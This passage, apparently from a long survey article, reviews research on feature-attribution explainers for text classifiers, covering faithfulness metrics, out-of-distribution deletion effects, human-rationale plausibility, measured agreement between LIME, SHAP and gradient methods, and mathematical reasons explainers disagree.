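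Each explanation scores best on one criterion, and any two criteria rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. The scores 12, 3, 2, 1 exactly predict the effect of removing any single feature. But features 1 and 2 on their own are worth only 1 point, because in this model they do little without another feature. The model is not especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

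The proof does not show how often this happens with real classifiers. DeYoung and colleagues' results contain at least one clear case. On e-SNLI, attention had slightly better comprehensiveness than random scores (0.105 against 0.081) but clearly worse sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487). *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reports that faithfulness metrics also disagree on tabular data. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares two pass/fail metrics on answers to commonsense questions. The two metrics disagreed in 48% of cases on average over four language models, about as often as two coin tosses would differ. The explanations in that study were written sentences, so the figure may not apply to highlighted words.

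*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared about ten hate-speech classifiers on each of two datasets, using attention as the explainer. Across the classifiers, comprehensiveness and sufficiency had correlations of −0.52 and −0.74 on the two datasets. Low sufficiency is good, so these negative correlations mean that the two tests tended to favour the same classifiers, although the paper calls this a trade-off. The conflict was between versions of the same test. The usual version deletes words, while a "soft" version shrinks each word's embedding in proportion to its attribution score. The two versions of comprehensiveness had correlations of 0.41 and 0.01. The two versions of sufficiency had correlations of −0.46 and −0.21, so the soft version tended to reverse the order of the classifiers. With only about ten classifiers per dataset, none of these correlations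 is precise.

One response is to test the tests. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines the diagnosticity of a metric F as the probability that it prefers explanation u to explanation v when u really is more faithful:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Nobody knows the true rationale for a neural network's prediction, so in practice u comes from an explainer and v is a random explanation. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports that sufficiency and comprehensiveness did better than other metrics by this standard. This is a weak test, because a metric that can distinguish LIME from random words may still not help in choosing between LIME and Integrated Gradients, and an explainer can score better than random words without being very faithful.

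Shanklin and colleagues doubt that better measurement can settle which test is right, because a rationale is a set of words with no definite claim attached. Highlighting "superb" could mean that the word was enough for the label, which is true of the either-word classifier, or that the label depended on the word, which is false of it. The team rewrote eight published criteria in a common form and found that they differ in which altered inputs they use, which model responses count in an explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. They argue that the criteria test different claims, and that anyone who picks one should justify the choice by how people will use the explanation.

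Their case study is the notice a US lender must send when it refuses credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed listing the factors with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and high utilization (using much of the available credit) add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. A delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 evenly, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting the utilization figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

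Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would fix this case, but it fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, a structure like that in the "superb" and "brilliant" example. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule that handles both cases.

Their approach is still useful for a content moderator who has to explain why a model removed a post. If the user wants to know what to delete so the post can stay up, comprehensiveness is the better test, because deleting only one of two offending phrases would not help. Sufficiency is better if the moderator only has to show that the post contained enough to break a rule, since one phrase would be enough.

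### Texts with missing words

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both require running the classifier on texts that nobody would write, such as a review reduced to "superb". The either-word classifier follows its rule on any fragment, but a real classifier wasn't trained on fragments and may give odd predictions for them. Its probability might therefore fall more because the text is strange than because evidence was removed.

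Hooker and colleagues (2019) raised this worry and proposed a test called ROAR, which removes the high-scoring features and retrains the model on what is left. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object that ROAR evaluates large sets of explanations at once and cannot test the explanation of a single decision. They also think the worry needs a better argument, because for one trained model, removing the words is clearly what caused the probability to fall. In their view, the problem is that people expect a word's importance to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs unlike the training data, the output also depends on chance factors such as the random numbers used to start training.

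For example, someone might train BERT, a widely used transformer, to classify the sentiment of single words, then measure a word's importance by replacing it with a mask token, a placeholder for a missing word. The mask token never appeared in the training examples, so training did not determine what probability the model outputs for it, yet every importance score depends on that probability.

Hase and colleagues removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens in five different ways and measured the model's accuracy. Accuracy stayed highest when they replaced the tokens with the mask token or blocked the network's attention to them. Setting the embeddings to zero gave accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than the mask token for BERT on film-review sentences. Averaging the predictions over plausible replacement words, which other researchers had proposed, was regularly more than 10 points worse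 than the best method. A faithfulness score therefore depends partly on how the researcher removes the words.

One proposed remedy is to include shortened texts in training. Each batch contains every text twice under the same label, once complete and once with only 5 to 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets but raised accuracy on shortened texts by up to 22.9 points. It also changed how explainers ranked on the sentence pairs of SNLI. Anchors, a method that looks for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction, beat LIME on the normally trained models but lost to it on the models with the extra training. LIME's sufficiency, where lower is better, went from 20.0 to 27.1 on a scale of 100, and that of Anchors went from 11.9 to 31.0.

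This remedy requires training a new classifier, so it cannot test explanations of one already in use. It also trains the model to predict labels from fragments that may contain no evidence for them, which could change the words it relies on. Some researchers instead train a separate model to evaluate shortened texts, but Hase and colleagues point out that this model may not behave like the one whose decision needs explaining.

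Without such precautions, a developer can exploit the difference between whole and shortened texts. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrates this with an added procedure that detects which kind of input the classifier has received. On Evidence Inference, a dataset of articles about clinical trials, comprehensiveness rose from 0.13 to 0.61 for attention and from 0.05 to 0.65 for random words, while the F1 score on the task stayed at 58.2. With the added procedure, random words scored about four times as high as LIME did without it.

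A model can also be trained on text with missing words from the start. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by filling in masked words, with anything from none to all of the text masked. It learns to treat a mask as "no information at this position", so text with masked words is an ordinary input for it. They report average benchmark results within roughly 10% of those of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Training a model this way would not settle the conflict over "superb", because the either-word classifier already behaves predictably on every fragment.

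### Plausibility and human disagreement

Plausibility also measures agreement, but between a rationale and human markings, and its calculation doesn't use the model. Two explainers that both highlight the words a person would mark will have high agreement and high plausibility, whether or not the classifier used those words.

In DeYoung and colleagues' results on film reviews, attention matched the human markings best, followed by gradients and then LIME, but the order was reversed for comprehensiveness. One explainer can also lead on both measures, as LIME did on e-SNLI.

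How well people perform with an explanation is no better a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

Disagreement among human annotators also makes plausibility harder to measure. Muscato and colleagues used two datasets with human rationales. HateXplain contains posts from Twitter and Gab, each marked by three annotators, and HateBRXplain contains Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, each marked by two experts. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance), was 0.49 for rationales and 0.42 for labels on HateXplain, and 0.62 for rationales and 0.75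 for labels on HateBRXplain. The average overlap between annotators' marked words was 0.67 on HateBRXplain and presumably 0.35 on HateXplain, though the paper prints the name HateBRXplain for both figures.

One HateXplain post attacks people who support immigration. Two annotators labeled it hate speech and marked "illegal" among other words. The third labeled it only offensive and did not mark "illegal", but did mark "culture", "refugees" and "idiot", which the others had not. The words marked by the two who agreed on the label had a Jaccard overlap of 0.83. Their overlaps with the third annotator's words were 0.56 and 0.44. Part of the disagreement over words may come from disagreement over the label, because annotators who choose different labels are justifying different things.

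A majority vote turns such markings into a single rationale and hides the disagreement. Muscato and colleagues also tried keeping every word that any annotator had marked, and weighting words by how many annotators had marked them. Their results depended heavily on how they scored plausibility. With one training method, the classifier trained on majority rationales scored 0.141 on set overlap, and the one trained on every marked word scored 0.495. The order reversed on a measure of how well the attention weights ranked the marked words above the others, where the same two classifiers scored 0.745 and 0.239. Across all the HateXplain classifiers, the correlation between the two measures was 0.01.

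Muscato and colleagues also asked five people to rate forty of a model's rationales on criteria including plausibility and faithfulness. The raters judged faithfulness by considering whether removing the highlighted words would probably change the prediction. For one post, four of the five gave the top score. They had seen the text, the predicted label and the highlights, but could not run the classifier on a changed text, so their ratings reflect how convincing they found the highlights. Someone who has planted a cue in the training data can judge faithfulness better, because they know at least one word the model relies on.

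## How often do explainers agree about the same model?

Two explainers that score the same text for the same classifier often rank the words very differently. How much they differ depends on the classifier, the task and whether one explainer builds on the other. The most detailed evidence comes from Neely and colleagues and from Krishna and colleagues, whose papers first appeared in 2021 and 2022. The text classifiers they tested were small even then, so the results are for older models. Measurements on newer models are scattered, and their results are mixed.

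### Six explainers on two classifiers

Neely and colleagues trained a DistilBERT classifier and a BiLSTM classifier on each of five datasets. A BiLSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. In IMDb (film reviews) and SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews), the classifier decides whether a text is positive or negative. The other three datasets contain pairs of texts. In MNLI and SNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from the other, and in Quora Question Pairs, whether two questions ask the same thing.

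The researchers trained each classifier three times from different random seeds and drew 500 test texts for each copy. They scored every token with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, attention and the SHAP variants based on Integrated Gradients (Grad-SHAP) and on DeepLIFT (Deep-SHAP). Their measure was Kendall's tau over all the tokens in a text, averaged over texts and copies. These are some of the results for SST-2:

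| Pair of explainers | DistilBERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.05 | 0.11 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.87 means that two explainers put about 93% of word pairs in the same order. A tau of 0.05 means about 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. So Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agreed almost completely about the BiLSTM and hardly at all about DistilBERT, although the two classifiers were about equally accurate on SST-2 (83% and 84%).

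The mean tau of 0.05 has a standard deviation of 0.19, which presumably describes the spread between sentences. Random orderings of 20 words give tau values centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.16. The two explainers' rankings on DistilBERT were therefore about as similar as unrelated rankings would be, and a tau of 0.2 or 0.3 on a single sentence would not be strong evidence of better agreement.

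Explainers that build on one another agreed more. Across the five datasets tested with DistilBERT, correlations were 0.39 to 0.55 between Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, and 0.45 to 0.60 between DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP. But Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP correlated at only 0.04 to 0.18, even though both approximate the same Shapley values. So someone who knows only that a tool "uses SHAP" can't predict very well which words it will highlight.

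Attention agreed weakly with every other explainer on both classifiers, with no correlation above 0.32. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, gives averages that leave out pairs in which one explainer builds on the other. On DistilBERT, attention had an average tau of 0.17 with the attribution methods, which was higher than the 0.11 those methods averaged with one another. Attention agreed less with the attribution methods than they did with one another only on the BiLSTM, where the averages were 0.18 and 0.43.

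### Single texts and pairs of texts

The average correlations among attribution methods differ considerably by dataset. The figures below are calculated from the published correlations, again excluding attention and pairs in which one explainer builds on the other.

| Dataset | Input | DistilBERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | one review | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| SST-2 | one sentence | 0.10 | 0.66 |
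| MNLI | two sentences | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| SNLI | two sentences | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Quora | two questions | 0.06 | 0.23 |

For the BiLSTM, explainers agreed far more on single texts (0.66 on average) than on pairs (0.27). For DistilBERT, the averages were 0.10 on single texts and 0.11 on pairs, and the datasets with the highest and lowest agreement both consisted of pairs. Neely and colleagues conclude that explainers agree more on single texts, especially for the BiLSTM, but in these averages only the BiLSTM shows that effect.

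Explainers don't necessarily agree less on harder tasks. Both classifiers had their lowest accuracy on MNLI (67% for the BiLSTM and 78% for DistilBERT), but for both, the explainers agreed more on MNLI than on the other two sentence-pair datasets.

### When the highlights look alike

One SST-2 sentence shows why a low tau should be interpreted with some care. Its average tau was 0.01, even though the explainers seemed to highlight roughly the same words when Neely and colleagues coloured them by score. Nearly all of the explainers except Integrated Gradients picked out "technically".

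Suppose two explainers agree on the most important word in a 20-word sentence but order the other 19 at random. Tau will average only 0.10, because the top word is in just 19 of the 190 word pairs. A reader who only wants the main reason for the label would still say the explainers agree.

In another example, from MNLI, the explainers marked different words as important in the sentence pair "But there are many more who still need our help" and "10,000 people still need our help". The average tau was 0.05, slightly higher than for the sentence on which the explainers seemed to agree. The researchers got similar results with Spearman's and Pearson's correlations, but those, like tau, use every word.

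### News texts compared with tables and images

Krishna and colleagues looked at the top-k words as well as the full ranking. Their text classifier was an LSTM that sorted news texts into four topics with 91% accuracy. They explained its predictions on 7,600 test texts with six explainers: LIME, saliency, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values from random subsets of the input).

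For most pairs of explainers, fewer than 10% of the top 11 positions held the same word in both rankings. Matching exact positions is a strict standard, though, and chance would give only about 2% in an average text of about 44 words. The explainers agreed more on which words were in the top 11, regardless of order. Saliency and input times gradient, for example, shared 61% of these words. Chance would give 25%, so the overlap corrected for chance is about 0.48, which is well short of a shared rationale.

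The gradient methods agreed with one another more than with LIME or KernelSHAP, and the difference grew as k rose from 3 to 11. LIME's rank correlation with the other five explainers averaged 0.27, and KernelSHAP's averaged 0.11.

The team found more disagreement on news texts than on two tabular datasets, COMPAS and German Credit. The comparison is a little unfair to text because for COMPAS they mostly used the top five of seven features, where chance alone gives an overlap of 0.71. Rank correlation doesn't have this problem, and it still showed serious conflicts on COMPAS. For a neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of explainers had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, meaning they tended to order the features in opposite ways.

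Explainers disagreed about the neural network at least as much as they did about logistic regression. This fits the contrast between DistilBERT and the BiLSTM, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models may be harder for any explainer to approximate. Agreement did not differ drastically between the datasets with 7 and 128 features, although LIME and KernelSHAP agreed noticeably less with the other explainers on the dataset with 128.

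The highest and lowest agreement both came from images. When LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of a picture, such as the outline of an object, their feature agreement was 0.95 and their rank correlation 0.90. The rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, was 0.001. Larger units probably raise agreement, as they did when Kamp and colleagues compared phrases instead of tokens. But the two image comparisons also used different explainers, so it's unclear how much of the difference the units caused.

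### What data scientists do about conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies in technology and finance. Twenty-two said they almost always used several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) said they had often seen the explainers disagree. The team recruited the interviewees through groups and mailing lists for explainable machine learning, so they use these tools a lot, and 84% is probably too high for data scientists in general.

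Twenty-four of the interviewees thought the scores were not directly comparable, and most worried instead about differences in the top features, their order or their sign. One described two explanations of the same refused loan, where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other. That is a serious conflict for a lender who has to give the applicant a reason, even if every other feature matches.

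In a second study, 25 people compared pairs of explanations of a COMPAS prediction. Twelve had also taken part in the interviews, and 13 of the 25 were academics. The researchers had picked pairs that disagreed strongly by their own measures. In 68% of their answers, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed, which suggests that the measures capture disagreement people notice, though far from perfectly.

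The participants then said which explanation they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and input times gradient 7% of the time, and in 38% of cases they answered that it depended. Their reasons fell into a few groups:

- In 33% of cases they preferred a method for its theory, its stability or the date of its paper.
- In 32% one explanation fitted their intuition better.
- In 23% they thought LIME and SHAP suited tabular data.

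People who choose between explanations by intuition favour plausible ones, and they could reject an explanation that shows the model using an unexpected cue, such as the "Posting" header in the newsgroup messages.

Finally, the researchers asked participants about their everyday work. Of the 19 who used explainers and answered these questions, 14 had seen disagreements. Half of these 14 settled them with personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or one with good documentation. Another 36% had no clear way to settle them, and 14% would use a measure of faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used ad hoc rules or were unsure, combines the first two groups. It describes 12 of these 14 people, although the paper's introduction presents it as a share of all participants.

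### Measurements on newer models

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report agreement between explainers, usually as a side result. The highest figure for a language model comes from *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025), which uses LIME and SHAP to score the words behind a large language model's predictions on Banking77, a dataset of questions from bank customers. The two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.8. Pearson's correlation is calculated from the scores themselves, so two explainers could reach 0.8 by giving very large scores to the same one or two words per question while ordering the rest quite differently.

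Results are fairly similar for another language-model classifier, which labels sentences with emotions. *PLEX* (2025) introduces an explainer of that name and compares it with LIME. The two chose the same top word nearly 80% of the time, but they shared only 55% of their top two words and about 50% of their top three. That works out to about 0.8, 1.1 and 1.5 shared words, so the second and third words each added much less agreement than the first. The overlap then rose steadily as the lists grew longer. Longer lists overlap more even when the words are chosen at random, though the paper treats the rise as a sign of consensus on the broader set of important words.

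LIME and gradients seem to agree less in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), a study of language models that answer commonsense questions and explain their answers. LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients each ranked the same candidate explanations for 10,880 questions. They ranked the same explanation first only about 20% of the time, although their full rankings agreed moderately. Both methods ranked whole explanations rather than single words, so this is only indirect evidence about rationales.

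Explainers can also choose the same features but rank them differently outside text. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on a credit risk model. The two explainers shared eight of their top ten features, but tau among those eight was only 0.43, which could plausibly be due to chance. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh for SHAP. A lender using LIME would therefore give a different main reason than one using SHAP, though their lists of ten factors would be nearly the same.

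Little usable evidence shows how a change of domain affects agreement between explainers. Firmawan and Darnoto (2026), in *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, trained BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DeBERTa on film reviews and separately on hate speech. They explained the models' predictions on 50 neutral sentences, such as "This situation seems difficult to understand", and concluded that SHAP and attention agree less when the domain changes.

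The reported numbers don't clearly support this conclusion. The paper defines its measure as the Spearman correlation between SHAP and attention, which should give one value for each trained model, but it reports one value for SHAP (0.55 to 0.64) and another for attention (0.36 to 0.47). These may be correlations between each explainer's rankings for the film-review model and the hate-speech model, in which case they measure agreement between models. The paper also gives no comparison within a single domain, so there is no baseline for judging whether agreement fell.

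The hate-speech models are also questionable because the best of the four had an accuracy of 91%, lower than that of a program that always answered "not hate speech". Such a program would be right about 94% of the time, since only 5.8% of the posts counted as hate speech.

### Where the results conflict

Explainers that build on one another are the most likely to agree closely, though on DistilBERT even these usually had a tau of only about 0.5. Among unrelated explainers, high agreement over the whole ranking is largely limited to the BiLSTM on sentiment. Agreement on the single most important word may be more common, but few of these studies report it.

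Results for LIME and SHAP are hard to reconcile. The two methods agreed closely on Banking77 and on image regions, and they were the best-matched pair when Kamp and colleagues compared explainers for DistilBERT on sentence pairs. Yet Neely and colleagues, also using DistilBERT, found correlations of only 0.01 to 0.24 between LIME and two SHAP variants, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. Part of the conflict may arise because "SHAP" covers methods that work differently. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP use the network's gradients or activations, whereas KernelSHAP removes parts of the input, as LIME does. This difference can't explain all of the conflict, because KernelSHAP averaged only 0.11 with the other explainers on news texts.

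Gradient methods also disagree with each other. Krishna and colleagues found relatively good agreement among them on news texts, including the 61% overlap between saliency and input times gradient, but the same two explainers consistently disagreed on COMPAS. Input times gradient also matched other explainers poorly in Kamp and colleagues' comparison. The classifiers and inputs differed between these experiments, so a ranking of explainer pairs from one experiment is a poor predictor of the ranking in another.

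It is also unclear whether agreement will keep falling as models grow. The drop from the BiLSTM to DistilBERT suggests that it might. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) offers a reason for more optimism, although it measures how often the top word changes after a small edit to the text, not whether explainers agree. The top word changed in about 47% of texts for BERT and RoBERTa, but in only 12.5% for decoders, the type of model behind most chatbots. The rate was 44% lower for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with 7 billion. Steadier explanations would remove some of the disagreement caused by noise, but two explainers can each be perfectly steady and still name different words. None of these recent papers repeats the design of Neely and colleagues, with several explainers, datasets and training runs, on a large language model.

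## Why do explainers disagree about the same prediction?

Explainers disagree mainly because they measure different things. Researchers have never agreed on what it means for a word to contribute to a prediction, so two explainers can rank the same words differently without either being wrong. Srinivas complains in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that feature attribution still has no agreed definition despite thousands of papers on it. Krishna and colleagues left the causes of disagreement to later research, and several groups have since worked out parts of the answer mathematically.

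### Three correct sets of scores

Suppose a model scores how positive a text is by adding 0.6 points if "fun" is present and 1.0 if both "not" and "bad" are present. The text "not bad, fun" then scores 1.6.

| What the explainer measures | not | bad | fun | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the score when the word is removed | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | "not" and "bad" tie |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | "fun" |
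| Score of the word alone | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | "fun" |

Every number in the table is correct. Removing "not" leaves "bad, fun" and lowers the score by 1.0, to 0.6. The Shapley calculation adds the words in every possible order and averages the effect of each word. "Not" adds 1.0 when it comes after "bad", which happens in half of the orders, and nothing otherwise, so its average is 0.5. "Not" scores 0 by itself.

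"Fun" gets 0.6 in every row because its effect doesn't depend on the other words. "Not" and "bad" interact, meaning that each changes the effect of the other, and the three methods divide the 1.0 points from this interaction differently. Removal credits the full amount to both words, so the scores add up to 2.6 even though the text only scores 1.6. Shapley values split it equally. Scoring each word alone gives it to neither. (With "superb" and "brilliant", where either word was enough, removal made the opposite error and gave both words nothing.)

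Gradient methods can differ in the same way. Suppose each word has a value anywhere from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and the model multiplies the values of "not" and "bad". The gradients at the full text are then 1.0, 1.0 and 0.6, the same scores as removing each word gives. Integrated Gradients, starting from an empty text, gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the same as Shapley values.

### Interactions as a general cause

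*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) showed that many explainers disagree because they handle feature interactions differently. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* (Laberge and Ahmad, 2026) extends this to explainers that score groups of features, such as image patches. It proves that interactions between groups cause disagreements among explainers and among faithfulness metrics. Without such interactions, one explanation is the best according to all the faithfulness metrics.

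In the invented model, if the explainers treat "not bad" as a single unit, the score is the sum of a part for "not bad" and a part for "fun", so all three methods give 1.0 to "not bad" and 0.6 to "fun".

Laberge and Ahmad name explainers including occlusion, SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, but not the plain gradient. The plain gradient can disagree with the others even when an input has no other inputs to interact with. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a network with one input. Once its output levels off at 1, the gradient gives the input no credit, while Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit.

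Explainers disagree mainly because they differ in how they handle interactions and dependencies between features, according to *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026). Dependencies arise when some features tend to occur together. In the paper's toy model, explainers disagree even about a feature that enters the model linearly, with no interaction, so interactions are not the only cause.

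### What stands in for a missing word

Dependencies matter because an explainer that removes a word has to decide what the model would have seen instead. "Fun" in the invented model can get at least three different scores:

- If a blank replaces the word, the score falls by 0.6.
- If the explainer compares the text with a set of typical reviews, half of which contain "fun", the word is worth 0.3 on average without being in this text, so it gets credit only for the other 0.3.
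- If the explainer averages over training reviews that contain the remaining words, and every review with "not bad" also contains "fun", then removing "fun" costs nothing, because the other words imply it.

The second choice alone changes the top word. If "not" and "bad" never occur in the typical reviews, their Shapley values stay at 0.5, while the value for "fun" drops from 0.6 to 0.3.

Sarpong and Commey use the term "value function" for the rule that defines what it means for a word to be absent. A marginal value function fills the gap from reference texts and ignores the remaining words, as in the second choice, while a conditional one takes them into account, as in the third. The two agree only if the features are independent of one another, and words in a sentence rarely are. According to a theorem by Janzing and colleagues, as paraphrased by Sarpong and Commey, the two kinds of Shapley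 value can differ by an arbitrary factor when two features are perfectly correlated. "The Shapley value" of a word is therefore ambiguous unless the paper reporting it also states which value function it used.

Integrated Gradients has a similar problem because its results depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which switching from an all-zeros baseline to an average input could reverse the sign of most features' attributions. Sarpong and Commey don't count this as a failure if the researcher states the baseline, because changing the baseline changes the question being asked. That seems right, but it doesn't much help a user who sees only highlighted words.

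### The size of the neighbourhood

LIME takes its scores from a linear model fitted to altered copies of the text, and those scores depend on how far the copies are from the original. Suppose an explainer keeps each word of "not bad, fun" with probability p and makes enough copies that random error is negligible. The linear model then scores "fun" at 0.6 for any p, but scores "not" and "bad" at p each, because "not" helps only in copies that also kept "bad".

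When the copies keep 90% of the words, "not" and "bad" score highest, at 0.9. When they keep 30%, "fun" scores highest, at 0.6, while "not" and "bad" score 0.3. As the share of words kept approaches 1, the scores approach those from removing one word at a time, and as it approaches 0, they approach the scores each word gets on its own. Changing how heavily LIME weights copies close to the original text has a similar effect.

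Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, turned this idea into a general account. They show that eight common explainers all fit a simple linear model g to the classifier f around one input x₀:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\ \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here ξ is a random change to the input, 𝒵 is the neighbourhood from which the changes come, 𝒢 is the set of linear models, and the loss ℓ measures how badly g matches f. The eight explainers differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss:

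| Explainer | Altered inputs | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Features removed at random, mostly close to the original | Output |
| KernelSHAP | Features removed at random, with Shapley weights | Output |
| Occlusion | One feature removed | Change in output |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Random noise added | Output |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added | Gradient |
| Gradient | Vanishingly small noise added | Gradient |
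| Integrated Gradients | Input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | Gradient |
| Input times gradient | Input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Gradient |

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model could achieve over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits the classifier in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least d. For the invented model, d is 0.25 when measured as absolute error, because no linear model with one score for each of the three words plus a constant can get closer than that on all eight subsets of the words. For example, the removal scores exactly predict the effect of removing any one word, but they imply that removing "not" and "bad" together lowers the model's output by 2.0, when it actually lowers it by 1.0.

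The proof takes the input where the explanation fits worst and builds a neighbourhood that contains it. The theorem therefore guarantees that a neighbourhood with a poor fit exists, but not that this neighbourhood matters. The theorem also allows d to be zero, which happens when the classifier is itself linear.

Even then, explainers can rank features differently. For a linear classifier, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return each feature's weight, while the other five return the weight multiplied by the feature's value. A feature with weight 2 and value 0.1 scores 2 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. A feature with weight 0.5 and value 1 scores 0.5 in both, so the two groups rank these features in opposite orders. This can't happen if the features only record whether a word is present, since every present word has the value 1, but it can happen with embeddings.

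The team found the same division in an experiment with a neural network that predicted life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. On 100 test cases, the gradient and SmoothGrad gave explanations similar to each other, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and input times gradient formed a second group with similar explanations. The researchers then changed the features that each explainer had scored lowest, which should barely affect the prediction. The gradient and SmoothGrad did best when the researchers added noise to those features, and the second group did best when they set them to zero. So a faithfulness test that deletes words is likely to favour explainers that also work by deletion.

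This account applies less well to text than to tabular data. A word can be present or absent, which suits LIME and KernelSHAP, but it can also be replaced by any of thousands of others. Deleting "bad" from "not bad" may show little about the effect of replacing it with "good". Han and colleagues conclude that none of the eight explainers suits discrete inputs of this kind.

DeepLIFT falls outside the framework because it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Sarpong and Commey list conditions under which one version of DeepLIFT matches Integrated Gradients for small changes to the input. One condition is that the network has no skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. DistilBERT has skip connections, so it isn't surprising that the two explainers hardly agreed on that model in Neely and colleagues' tests. But the conditions also rule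 out the BiLSTM, because its gates multiply one value by another, yet the two explainers agreed closely on its sentiment predictions.

### Noise, outputs and preferred words

Explainers that estimate Shapley values from a sample of word orders add random error. In the invented model, each order gives "not" a score of either 1.0 or 0, depending on whether "bad" comes before it, and gives "bad" the other score. "Fun" always gets 0.6. With nine random orders, the explainer ranks "not" or "bad" first in 51% of runs, although "fun" has the highest true Shapley value. With 99 orders, this falls to about 4%. More computing time therefore largely removes this source of disagreement, but it won't bring Shapley values closer to the scores from single removals.

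Explainers can also differ in the output they explain. Suppose the invented model labels a text positive if it scores at least 0.8. "Not bad" is enough for that label by itself and "fun" isn't, so the Shapley values for the label are 0.5 for "not", 0.5 for "bad" and 0 for "fun". "Fun" therefore ranks last when the label is explained, although it ranks first when the score is.

A more common choice is whether to explain the probability of a class or its logit, the raw score from which the network calculates that probability. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built small networks whose workings they knew in advance. In one of them, some features add the same amount to the logit of every class. These features don't affect the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If "film" were such a feature in a review classifier, an explainer applied to the positive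 logit would give it credit, but one applied to the probability would not. The team also reports an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library, so some disagreements may come from the software rather than the method.

Some explainers also seem to score certain kinds of tokens higher than others. Kamp and colleagues, for example, found punctuation among the tokens that gradient-based explainers scored highest. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding could cause this, because when two words have the same gradient, the one with the larger embedding values gets the higher score.

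Explainers may also detect the same phrase but mark different words in it, which would help explain why Kamp and colleagues found more agreement on phrases than on tokens. If one explainer marks "not" in "not bad" and another marks "bad", both have probably detected the same interaction between the two words.

It is unclear how much each of these causes contributes to disagreement on real text classifiers. Han and colleagues tested their account on tables, and Laberge and Ahmad tested theirs on tables and images. Explainers may disagree more on DistilBERT than on the BiLSTM because words interact more in DistilBERT, or because gradients become erratic in deeper networks, which Sarpong and Commey describe as a known problem. Neely and colleagues' correlations can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

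### What the impossibility results prove

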